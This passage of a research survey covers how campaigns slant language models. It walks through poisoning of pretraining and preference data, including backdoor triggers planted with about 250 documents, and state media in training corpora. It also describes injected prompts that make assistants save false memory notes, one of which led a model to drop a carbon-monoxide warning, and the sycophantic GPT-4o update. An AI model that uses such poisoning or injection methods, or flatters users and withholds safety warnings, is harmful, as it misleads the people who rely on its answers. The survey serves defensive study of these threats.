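For the last step they used the filters behind Dolma 3, the collection on which OLMo 3 was trained. Basic rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. Multiplying the three gives 5.5%, and the whole estimate is

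0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. In earlier experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger. At 0.13%, getting that many into the training set would take about 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013).

An attempt here means trying a page picked at random from the crawl, and most such pages have no comment section. Only about 6,300 of the 190,000 attempts would place a comment, so someone who could tell in advance which pages accept comments would need far fewer attempts.

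P(injectable) is the least certain of the three numbers. It includes every page where the team detected comments, but in a separate count only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. Applying that share would lower the estimate to 0.03% and raise the number of attempts to about 820,000. But in that count, comments also seemed to appear on a much larger part of the crawl, which would raise the estimate. Spam protection that doesn't show up in a saved page would lower it.

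Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The 0.13% figure is an upper limit. To reach it, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows comments, which means roughly 70 million comments in a crawl of about 2 billion pages.

A comment's wording seems to have little effect on whether it gets through the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Having GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had survived, did not significantly raise the survival rate. Filters judge the page as a whole, so they usually keep or remove a short comment on a well-written page along with the rest of the page.

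These findings apply to one open pipeline. A company that filters more strictly or discards comments during extraction would get a lower figure. The estimate covers only whether comments enter the data. Graf and colleagues ran separate training experiments to see whether such comments change a model.

### From the archive to a trained model

Campaigns that own their websites do not need a comment section, so the first factor in the formula does not limit them. DFRLab's April 2026 audit found that the number of archived English Pravda articles rose from 37 to about 40,000 in a year, and that the site itself grew even faster.

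Filtering can keep archived pages out of a model's training data. At the survival rates Zhang and colleagues measured for average English pages, C4's filters would keep about 22,000 of the 40,000 Pravda articles, FineWeb's about 12,000, and DCLM-baseline's only a few hundred. These estimates are rough, and news-style articles may survive at higher rates than average pages, but the choice of pipeline would still matter a great deal.

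Zhang and colleagues knew of 36 pages of computer-generated nonsense that Common Crawl had captured in two of its 2025 crawls. The pages came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of such text. The team searched the FineWeb dataset releases made from those two crawls and found one of the 36 pages.

To find out what text a model had trained on, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a known article and let it continue. If the continuation matches the rest of the article, the model almost certainly trained on that article. The researchers used a base model because post-training makes a chat assistant less likely to continue a text this way.

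One test used an RT article from January 2023 about the supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and Meta's model reproduced it almost verbatim. DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving is probably why. The model could also have learned the text from copies elsewhere, because Meta does its own filtering and has not published the resulting dataset.

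The researchers also tried text from RRN, a website of the long-running Russian influence operation Doppelgänger. The model reproduced none of it, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 RRN pages during 2023. DFRLab treats this as evidence that archiving alone does not get text into a model.

That conclusion is sound in general, but the test is weak evidence that Meta had excluded RRN, because models fail to reproduce most of what they train on. *TildeOpen LLM* prompted its model with the first half of each of 965 documents known to be in its training data. Only 51 of the continuations overlapped substantially with the real second half, and most of those were translations or computer code. Llama 3.1 405B is far larger and probably memorises more, but RRN articles could still have been in its data without this test detecting them.

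The effect of the Pravda articles remains untested, because nearly all of them are newer than the model's training data. DFRLab predicts that they will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit supports the weaker claim that the articles are now available to any developer who trains on Common Crawl without removing them. DFRLab expects small companies and makers of open models to be the most exposed, because they rely more on public crawls and are less likely to filter them rigorously.

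### Defences in data collection

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers either delete comments before extraction or filter them separately, so that a planted comment doesn't pass the quality check just because it appears under a good article. Deleting all comments would also remove useful discussion, and it wouldn't keep out text that an operator publishes as an article, such as a Pravda page, a press release or an edited copy of Wikipedia.

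Provenance filters screen pages by origin rather than wording. A developer can remove listed domains, as the makers of TildeOpen did, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl for known campaign sites before training. This is the most direct defence against the Pravda network, because researchers have already catalogued its domains. Filtering by origin works less well once other sites repeat the material. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda domains missed most of the marked documents because mainstream sites carried the narratives too. The state-media text in CulturaX shows that copying also defeats such lists in Chinese. Operators can also register new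 domains, so a list is always out of date.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and flagging those where new comments have appeared. Ordinary comments appear between crawls too, so a flag would only justify a closer look. Many pages would also have no recent copy for comparison. About a third of the addresses in the August 2026 crawl were new, as every freshly published campaign article would be. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. If someone adds a comment to an old, quiet page, the crawler may not collect it for a long time, and a comment that was already there on the first visit would never show up as a change.

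Website owners can stop some planted comments before a crawler arrives by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and using software that detects repetitive messages. Of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues catalogued, 85.2% run on WordPress, so making its default settings stricter could protect a large part of the web. Moderation does not help on abandoned blogs, and it may miss varied comments written by people with real accounts. If a crawler visits before a moderator deletes a comment, the comment stays in the archived copy.

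## What slanted training data does to a model

Once a page has passed the crawlers and filters, it becomes part of a model's training data. Whether it changes the model's answers depends mainly on how much other text covers the same subject and on what training comes later.

### How repetition changes probabilities

Suppose a training collection contains 1,000 passages about Crimea that begin "In 2014 Russia". In 900 of them the next word is "annexed", and in 100 it is "regained". After "Russia", the model calculates a score for every word in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The training software then raises the score of the word that actually comes next, by more if the model had given it a low probability, and lowers the scores of the others.

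Let p be the probability the model gives to "regained" and q the share of passages that use it. Each passage with "regained" pushes the word's score up in proportion to 1 − p, and each passage with "annexed" pushes it down in proportion to p. The average push is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

Training moves the probability a model gives a word toward the word's share of the text, so the probability of "regained" settles near 10% here. If a campaign adds 900 more passages with "regained", its share rises to 1,000 out of 1,900, or about 53%, and it becomes the more likely word. The calculation includes only passages about Crimea, so the result is the same whether the rest of the collection has a million pages or a billion.

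A real model is more complicated. It uses the same weights for many different sentences, so training on text in one wording can change its answers to questions in another, and later training on other subjects can partly undo the change. The effect also depends on context. If "regained" appears mostly on Russian-language pages, the model may come to use it mostly when someone asks in Russian.

Researchers often measure this kind of slant by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two rival statements, such as "HP makes better printers than Epson" and the reverse. They multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each statement and note which product is higher. This method can detect a preference that the model rarely expresses unprompted. But it records only which statement is more probable, so a tiny change that reverses the order counts as much as a large one.

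In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued models' pretraining on false statements. Probability moved from correct answers to false ones in sudden jumps between saved versions of a model. When all the added text was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. One model answered "puck" in every question format before the training, but afterwards it answered "ball" to direct and true-or-false questions, so a test that used only another format could have missed the change.

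In the same experiments, common and concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the models had the same exposure to both. Obscure subjects may still be the easiest to influence in practice, because a campaign to change a common fact would have to compete with the many correct web pages about it, and the experiment removed that competition.

### Planted preferences and post-training

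Most early experiments on poisoning large language models tampered with post-training data, which outsiders can rarely reach. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead planted text in the pretraining data and checked whether its effects lasted. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted.

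One of their four experiments tested what they called belief manipulation, which means making a model favour one side of a comparison for every user who asks about it. The planted texts were dialogues about 100 comparisons, half between products and half between facts. The factual dialogues always gave the wrong answer. The team kept back ten questions on each comparison for testing, then post-trained the models on example dialogues and on pairs of better and worse answers. After both stages, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, on both products and facts. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas is slightly smaller and gave wrong areas for both.

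This was the first direct evidence that a slant planted in pretraining can survive into an assistant. But the dose was large. In a crawl of 2 billion pages, 0.1% would be 2 million pages, 50 times as many as the English Pravda pages DFRLab found in Common Crawl. Zhang, Rando and colleagues consider the dose achievable because earlier research estimated that outsiders could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which developers use heavily. The paper's much lower figure of 0.001% applies only to making a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The team did not test belief manipulation at that rate.

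Ordinary safety training overwrote one of the four attacks, in which the team tried to plant a phrase that would make models comply with harmful requests. But the models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour, since the phrase often made them produce incoherent text.

Graf and colleagues later ran a similar test to see whether planted comments that got through the filters would change a model. They trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3 and mixed in short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Each poisoned model received text about only one of these pairs. The team then post-trained the models with instruction tuning, using example dialogues that contained no planted text.

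The score is the percentage of test items on which a model gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the planted company. Clean models scored a little over 50%. The table shows how many points higher than clean models the poisoned models scored when 0.1% of their training tokens were planted. The planted texts had labels marking a user and an assistant in the first three columns of results, but no labels in the last.

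| Parameters | Base model | After instruction tuning | Share of the shift remaining | After tuning, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% | −0.3 |

The planted text shifted base models of every size by about the same amount, but tuning removed more of the shift in the larger ones. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, tuning reduced the shift from 19.0 points to 2.6. The remainder may be partly noise, because the team had only 20 test items for each pair of companies. After tuning, models of this size had shifted by 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at doses of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, so a hundredfold increase in planted text made no clear difference.

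Texts without labels moved the largest base model by 18.2 points, but tuning removed the whole shift. Of the texts tested, these are the closest to what a campaign would publish, because most campaign material is ordinary prose without labels. They are still not very close, because they were short questions with answers, and the team used only 40 per experiment, repeated many times.

In the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested, routine tuning removed most of the measured preference, even though it did not target the planted claims. DFRLab, however, holds that only full retraining can remove poisoned content, and the introduction to Graf and colleagues' paper gives a similar warning. The tuning may have suppressed the preference without erasing it, in which case other prompts or further training could bring it back. The team did not test for this. Retraining without the planted text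 is the surest way to eliminate its influence, but a developer who only wants to reduce the slant in answers may not need to retrain.

The downward trend with size is a weak basis for predictions about commercial models, which are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and found no clear relation between size and the persistence of planted preferences. They found lasting effects, while Graf and colleagues found that most of the effect disappeared. It is hard to tell why, because the two teams used different post-training data and Graf and colleagues used no preference training.

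### What 250 documents can do

The best-known number in this research, 250, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen.

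The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues showed that, for this behaviour, success depends on the number of documents and hardly at all on the percentage. They found the same in smaller experiments with a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German.

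This result does not show that 250 articles could change a model's opinion on a political question, though people often cite it as if it did. The trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, and gibberish follows it every time. In the terms of the Crimea example, q is 100%, and adding more clean text does not lower it. A political subject already has other text about it, which competes with the planted articles. On a given subject, 250 new articles make up 20% of the total if the collection already has 1,000 comparable ones, but 0.25% if it has 100,000. A collection 20 times larger will usually contain more competing articles too.

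The planted behaviour is also much simpler than an opinion. The model only has to produce random text after one fixed phrase, whereas a slant has to appear in answers to questions that users word in many different ways. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Users would also see no effect unless they entered the trigger phrase, while a campaign is meant to reach people who ask ordinary questions.

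The 250 documents that reliably planted a backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens. At the lowest dose in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on slightly more planted text, about 520,000 tokens, all favouring one company over one rival. The base model's score rose by 11.2 points, and 2.3 points remained after tuning. By this rough comparison, a similar amount of text had only a modest effect on a preference, even though all of it favoured the same company.

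A few hundred articles might still matter on a subject that almost nobody else writes about, such as an invented scandal involving a little-known official. The campaign could produce nearly all the text on that subject, as an attacker does for a trigger phrase. This is a reasonable inference from how training works, but Souly and colleagues did not test it.

They also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. But when they continued pretraining one model on clean text after planting the language-switching trigger, the trigger gradually became less reliable. The speed varied with how they had mixed the planted documents into the data, and they could not explain why. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) investigates whether text planted on the web can still make an AI agent take a harmful action after all the later stages of training.

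### Chinese state media from training data to answers

These experiments used artificial text and models that the researchers had trained for the purpose. Waight and colleagues instead began with text a government had produced and looked for its effects in commercial products. Their paper combines six studies.

The first was a count of documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX that closely matched state-directed text. The team gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. It then searched for documents that shared many five-word sequences with them. The search found 3.1 million, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. These make up the 1.64% reported earlier, a far higher share than the 0.1% used in the poisoning experiments.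 Documents about football or the weather matched at about the average rate, unlike political ones.

The threshold for a match was fairly low. When two research assistants checked pairs just above it, one judged that 85.6% involved copying and the other 94.8%. But the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state influences, so the team expects the true share to be higher.

The second study tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose training data is secret, had memorised the same material. The team chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated news and gave the models the first half of each. Each of the five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from other Chinese web text, so the companies had very probably trained on this material. But a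 model that has memorised a slogan won't necessarily agree with it when answering a question.

The third study, the Llama 2 13B experiment described earlier, is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data, so it alone shows directly that state media can cause slant. The researchers trained versions of the model on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics, and general Chinese web text. They asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change.

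General Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, though by less. Asked whether China's local elections are fair, the original model replied that they are "to a certain extent". After training on either scripted news or general web text, it dropped that qualification. The version trained on scripted news also praised the government's strict oversight, while the version trained on web text wrongly described the system as multi-party. Part of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and the government's scripts account only for the additional shift in the models trained on them.

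The experiment probably overstates how much 6,400 articles would matter in a commercial model. The researchers added the articles at the end of pretraining, without mixing in other text, and later examples tend to have more influence than earlier ones. The model had also seen little Chinese. But commercial models may train on millions of such documents. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

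Post-training did not remove the slant here, although it removed most of the preference for Citroën or Boeing. One reason may be that the example dialogues used in post-training were almost all in English, while the slanted answers were in Chinese. When the researchers translated the dialogues into Chinese, the slant weakened but did not disappear. This suggests that post-training counteracts slant better in the languages it covers, which would leave speakers of languages with little post-training data more exposed to slanted answers.

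The slant also spread to questions in other languages, mainly those that share characters with simplified Chinese. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, weaker in Korean, and somewhat present in English. If commercial models behave the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

The fourth study tested that prediction and produced the 75.3% figure for GPT-3.5 given earlier. The team translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each had come from. For questions that were not about China, they chose the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, so answers in Chinese were not simply more positive about everything.

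With a language model as judge, the figures for questions about China rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, however, larger models kept less of a planted preference after tuning. These results do not contradict each other, because commercial models of different sizes also differ in their data and post-training. But they are another reason not to assume larger models are safer.

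The fifth study used 952 real user questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, and found the same difference between languages. It also examined a sample of 98 conversations that Chinese-speaking users had with ChatGPT about Chinese politics. In 46 of them the user asked for a piece of writing, often for school or work, and in 29 the user sought information or an opinion. A slanted answer may therefore end up in an essay or report that other people read. The team estimated that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in the dataset were about Chinese politics.

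These two studies show that changing the language of a question changes the answer, but they don't show why. State media in the training data is one explanation, but independent Chinese writers may also write more favorably about their own country, and companies may post-train their models differently in each language. The researchers base their case for state media on how well it fits all six studies together, and they accept that each study alone has other possible explanations.

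### Beyond China

If control of the media produces the slant, the same pattern should appear in other countries. For their sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so that one government's media policy would strongly affect the text available in that language. They asked two GPT models and two Claude models about each country's institutions and leaders, both in that language and in English. The lower a country ranked for press freedom, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power. In the countries with the freest media, the Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while the GPT models' answers were somewhat more critical in the local one.

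This evidence is correlational, since nobody can assign press freedom to countries at random. But the pattern persisted when the researchers replaced English with Spanish as the comparison language, and when they used other measures of media freedom. It mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, which makes a general tendency to flatter governments in certain languages a less likely explanation. Other differences between countries could still contribute, such as laws that suppress online criticism of the government, as Russian law does on the war in Ukraine.

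A smaller test on a less political subject supports the broader idea that institutions can shape models' answers by publishing a lot of consistent text. The team examined how models answered questions about the vaccination schedules of more than 59 countries. The results suggested that public health authorities also influence models, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country.

Because most of the commercial models in these studies are now old, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the cross-country audit on current models. The newer models completed far more of the state-media phrases than the older ones. All of them still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and how far answers in the local language favoured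 the government was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. The pattern had persisted through two years of new models and safety work. But the team did not repeat the pretraining experiment at this scale, so the direct causal evidence still comes from models with 8 and 13 billion parameters.

A developer's choices can produce a much stronger slant than the one measured in American models. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. The Chinese government regulates DeepSeek directly, so it can influence the model through the company as well as through the web text used to train it.

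## How user ratings and saved memories can slant an assistant

Post-training can weaken a slant that a model learned from web text, but it can also introduce one. Some post-training data comes from people who compare or rate answers, so anyone who influences those ratings can change the model's answers for everyone. Once an assistant is in use, outsiders can also influence it by planting a note among those it saves about a user, though this affects only that user's account.

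### How a model learns from ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Developers first train the base model on example answers. They then give it many prompts, score its answers, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can reflect accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. When the scores come from people's judgements, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

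People cannot score every answer, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and its estimate of the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices raters made. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs of answers.

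A rating does not record why the rater chose an answer. If raters keep choosing answers that praise a certain company, the reward model will probably learn to score such praise highly, even if they chose those answers for other reasons.

### Biased pairs in the training data

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested how few biased pairs it takes to slant a model. They added pairs to two public datasets to favour or disfavour one of six subjects, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. The added pairs made up about 1% of one dataset and 5% of the other.

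In the smaller dataset, from Anthropic, the team compared slanted answers with the answers that human raters had originally preferred. A reward model trained on the clean data scored the slanted answer higher in 22% of cases, compared with 88% for one trained on the altered data. Both models predicted raters' choices on ordinary pairs with 71.8% accuracy, so a routine test of the reward model would not have revealed the change. When the team used the slanted reward models to train a language model, a single round roughly doubled the frequency of the intended mentions in most experiments.

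Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models in *POISONBENCH*, a benchmark first released in 2024. They altered 3% of the answer pairs in a dataset so that the winning answers mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Averaged over the four subjects, the increase in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point in one model to about 82 in another, and larger models were not consistently safer. But the increase depended on a trigger phrase in the user's message, and most models behaved almost normally without it. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a campaign aimed at ordinary users than *Best-of-Venom*, which used no trigger.

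Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered pairs. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, their results fit the formula

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the altered share of the data. They conclude that even a minimal amount of altered data can have a substantial effect. Their formula suggests otherwise for very small amounts. It gives a frequency of 0.06% with no altered pairs, 0.07% when they make up 0.1% of the data, and 4.5% when they make up 3%.

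Both experiments assume that an outsider can add or change pairs in the dataset. That is plausible when a developer downloads public preference data, but much harder with a company's private data.

### One user's votes

An ordinary user can only ask questions and rate the replies. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether that is enough to change a model for all its users. They simulated a user who steered a model towards false replies and voted for them. They then trained Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from this user.

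One false claim concerned an invented animal called a wag. In a test with two answer options, the model picked the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterward, depending on how the simulated user had worded the prompts. The 51% result is about what guessing would produce. The model made false choices more often about invented financial news, where the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. With only 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%. As in the pretraining experiments with hidden triggers, the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings do little to cancel the malicious ones because they concern other subjects.

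The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as assistants usually do. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them malicious, it did not repeat the invented facts or news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it did so in 16% of answers. It was easier to make the model write insecure code, which it did in 60% of open-ended answers after training on only 200 malicious ratings. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen a behavior the model already has than to teach it a new fact. They did not test political framing, but if they are right, it might also be easier to change than facts, since a model can already use both "annexed" and "rejoined".

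Nobody knows how many votes it would take to change a commercial model. Thousands of similar votes from one account would be easy to notice, so a campaign would probably need many accounts.

### Slant from honest ratings

Ratings can also change an assistant when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

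The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. This is the clearest case of user ratings helping to change a deployed assistant for everyone. The change was accidental and its symptom was obvious, whereas a small political lean would probably take longer to notice.

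Preference training can also strengthen a slant that is already in the model. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to write better answers when it used the word "AI" and worse ones when it did not. The judges, mostly another language model, chose the better answers and showed no preference for the word. Preference training still raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to almost 100%. In a simpler test, generating several answers and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest also increased brand promotion, sexism and populism in models trained in the same way.

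The effect disappeared when the biased and unbiased answers were equally good, so it matters whether real models write better when they are slanted. They could do so on a subject where most of the fluent text in the training data comes from one side, but the study did not look for such cases.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push many paid raters in the same direction. If they do, hiring more raters under the same conditions would not average out the error.

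### Notes planted in an assistant's memory

Assistants can save notes about a user's preferences, projects and instructions. In later conversations, software adds some or all of these notes to the text the model receives with the user's question, so a false note from a web page or document can influence answers long after the user has forgotten the source.

Companies are already trying to slant assistants through saved memories, a practice Microsoft (2026) calls "AI recommendation poisoning". Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Many of the links were behind buttons offering to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a ready-made prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

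All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools make such buttons easy to add. The practice extends generative engine optimisation from web pages to users' accounts. In a hypothetical example, Microsoft warns that someone could use the same method to make an assistant favour one news outlet. The report documents attempts but doesn't measure how many users got different answers as a result. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

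### What planted notes do to later answers

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested the whole process on six models by placing text in documents that a user might ask an assistant to read. When the models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved a false note about the user's preferences or beliefs in 64% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 99.8%. These rates are for text the team had refined through automated search. A simpler method from earlier research worked less than 5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude.

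The notes mostly affected related conversations. When a later question was on the same subject as the note, a separate memory program selected the note at least 90% of the time, and the note then influenced 42% to 85% of conversations, depending on the model. On unrelated questions, the program rarely selected the note, and when it did, the note influenced at most 6% of conversations. The team also took examples that had already worked and tried them on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, where 24 of 25 succeeded on each.

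A saved note about style can also cause an assistant to leave out important information. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), five models summarised a news article containing a request for AI assistants to keep answers short and leave out warnings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved this as the user's own preference every time. The models then answered questions about 100 everyday decisions. Gemini's answers lacked a critical piece of information 93% of the time, compared with 21% after the same article without the request. For DeepSeek, the figures were 84% and 7%. Almost none of these answers indicated that anything was missing.

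One user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain. Without the planted note, Gemini first warned against running it indoors or in the garage. With the note, it replied only "Under an eave or awning." That answer contains nothing false for a fact-checker to correct, but it leaves out the danger of carbon monoxide. On choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy, the two models also began picking an option without explaining the trade-off, one in 80% of answers and the other in 95%.

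Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna answered as usual, so not all current models have this vulnerability. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that a single planted item can influence later sessions, but that the effect varies greatly between memory systems.

*MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to an influence campaign than Cahyono's, where the planted line was not political. Once opinions from social media comments were in a personal agent's memory, they slanted its later answers on the same topic.

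### Ratings and memories compared

| | Ratings | Saved memories |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Everyone who uses the model | One account for each successful attempt |
| Speed | After the company next trains on the ratings | As early as the next conversation |
| Cost | Hundreds of malicious ratings in tests on small models; unknown for commercial ones | Very low with free tools, but the user has to click a link or have the assistant read a page |
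| Undoing it | The company must restore an older model or retrain | The user can delete the note, if they find it |
| Seen in use | An accidental change in ChatGPT | Attempts by 31 companies, with unknown effects on users |

A government that wants to slant answers for a whole country would gain more from biased ratings, but it would have to get the company to accept enough of them without knowing how the company uses them. Planting notes in an assistant's saved memories is easier to try, and it can reach many people if a popular page carries the text that plants them. The notes also leave a record in each account that a user or investigator can read, while biased ratings leave no such record outside the company.

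### Defences against biased ratings

Developers can drop raters who seem unreliable, but doing so can itself change what the model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Checking for consistency would also do little against an organised campaign, whose raters could all take the same position.

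Developers can also limit how much any one person's ratings count. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under an existing method, one rater who misreports their preferences can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. It proposes using the median of raters' estimated preferences instead. If five raters value a feature of an answer at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 100, the average is 22.4 but the median is 3, so the last rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

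The team also proved that, without further assumptions, any method that gives raters no incentive to misreport can produce a result k times worse for the group than the best possible one, where k is the number of raters. Their median rule avoids this by making extra assumptions and leaving raters a small incentive to misreport. The rule also depends on knowing which accounts belong to separate people, because someone who controls most of the accounts controls the median.

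Developers can also look for the biased ratings. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each rating affected a reward model's performance on a small set of trusted examples. The method found artificially biased ratings better than the other methods tested, but those ratings were biased toward long answers or flattery. To find political bias, a developer would first need a set of examples that people on different sides accept as neutral. Baumgärtner and colleagues found their slanted pairs hard to detect, but using separate data for the reward model and the language model reduced the pairs' effect.

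After the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, but detecting a political slant would require separate tests.

### Defences against planted memories

The simplest protection is to let users see and delete what an assistant has saved. Microsoft's Copilot does this, and it also filters known attack patterns and separates users' instructions from outside content. Users can easily spot a planted note that calls an unfamiliar company a trusted source, but not one that says they like short answers, and few people check their saved notes regularly.

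Developers can also instruct the model not to save anything that outside content tells it to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues found that refined instructions cut the attack's success rate to zero for Claude and Gemini. On Kimi K2.6, the rate for notes about preferences and beliefs fell from 95% to 6%. It rose again to 65% when the team adapted the planted text to the defence.

Software can scan saved notes for planted ones. Seo and colleagues' detector caught 82.1% of planted notes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine ones. If one note in 100 were planted, about 87% of flagged notes would be genuine, so automatically deleting every flagged note would remove many real preferences.

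Cahyono tested changes to how models use their notes, with notes describing an anxious user who preferred short answers and a request from the user to keep things simple. When instructed to mention any omission, Gemini disclosed most of the gaps, but the share of its answers lacking critical information fell only from 68% to 58%. Having the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile restored more of the missing information in four of the five models. Listing the points first can help even when nobody knows that a note is false.

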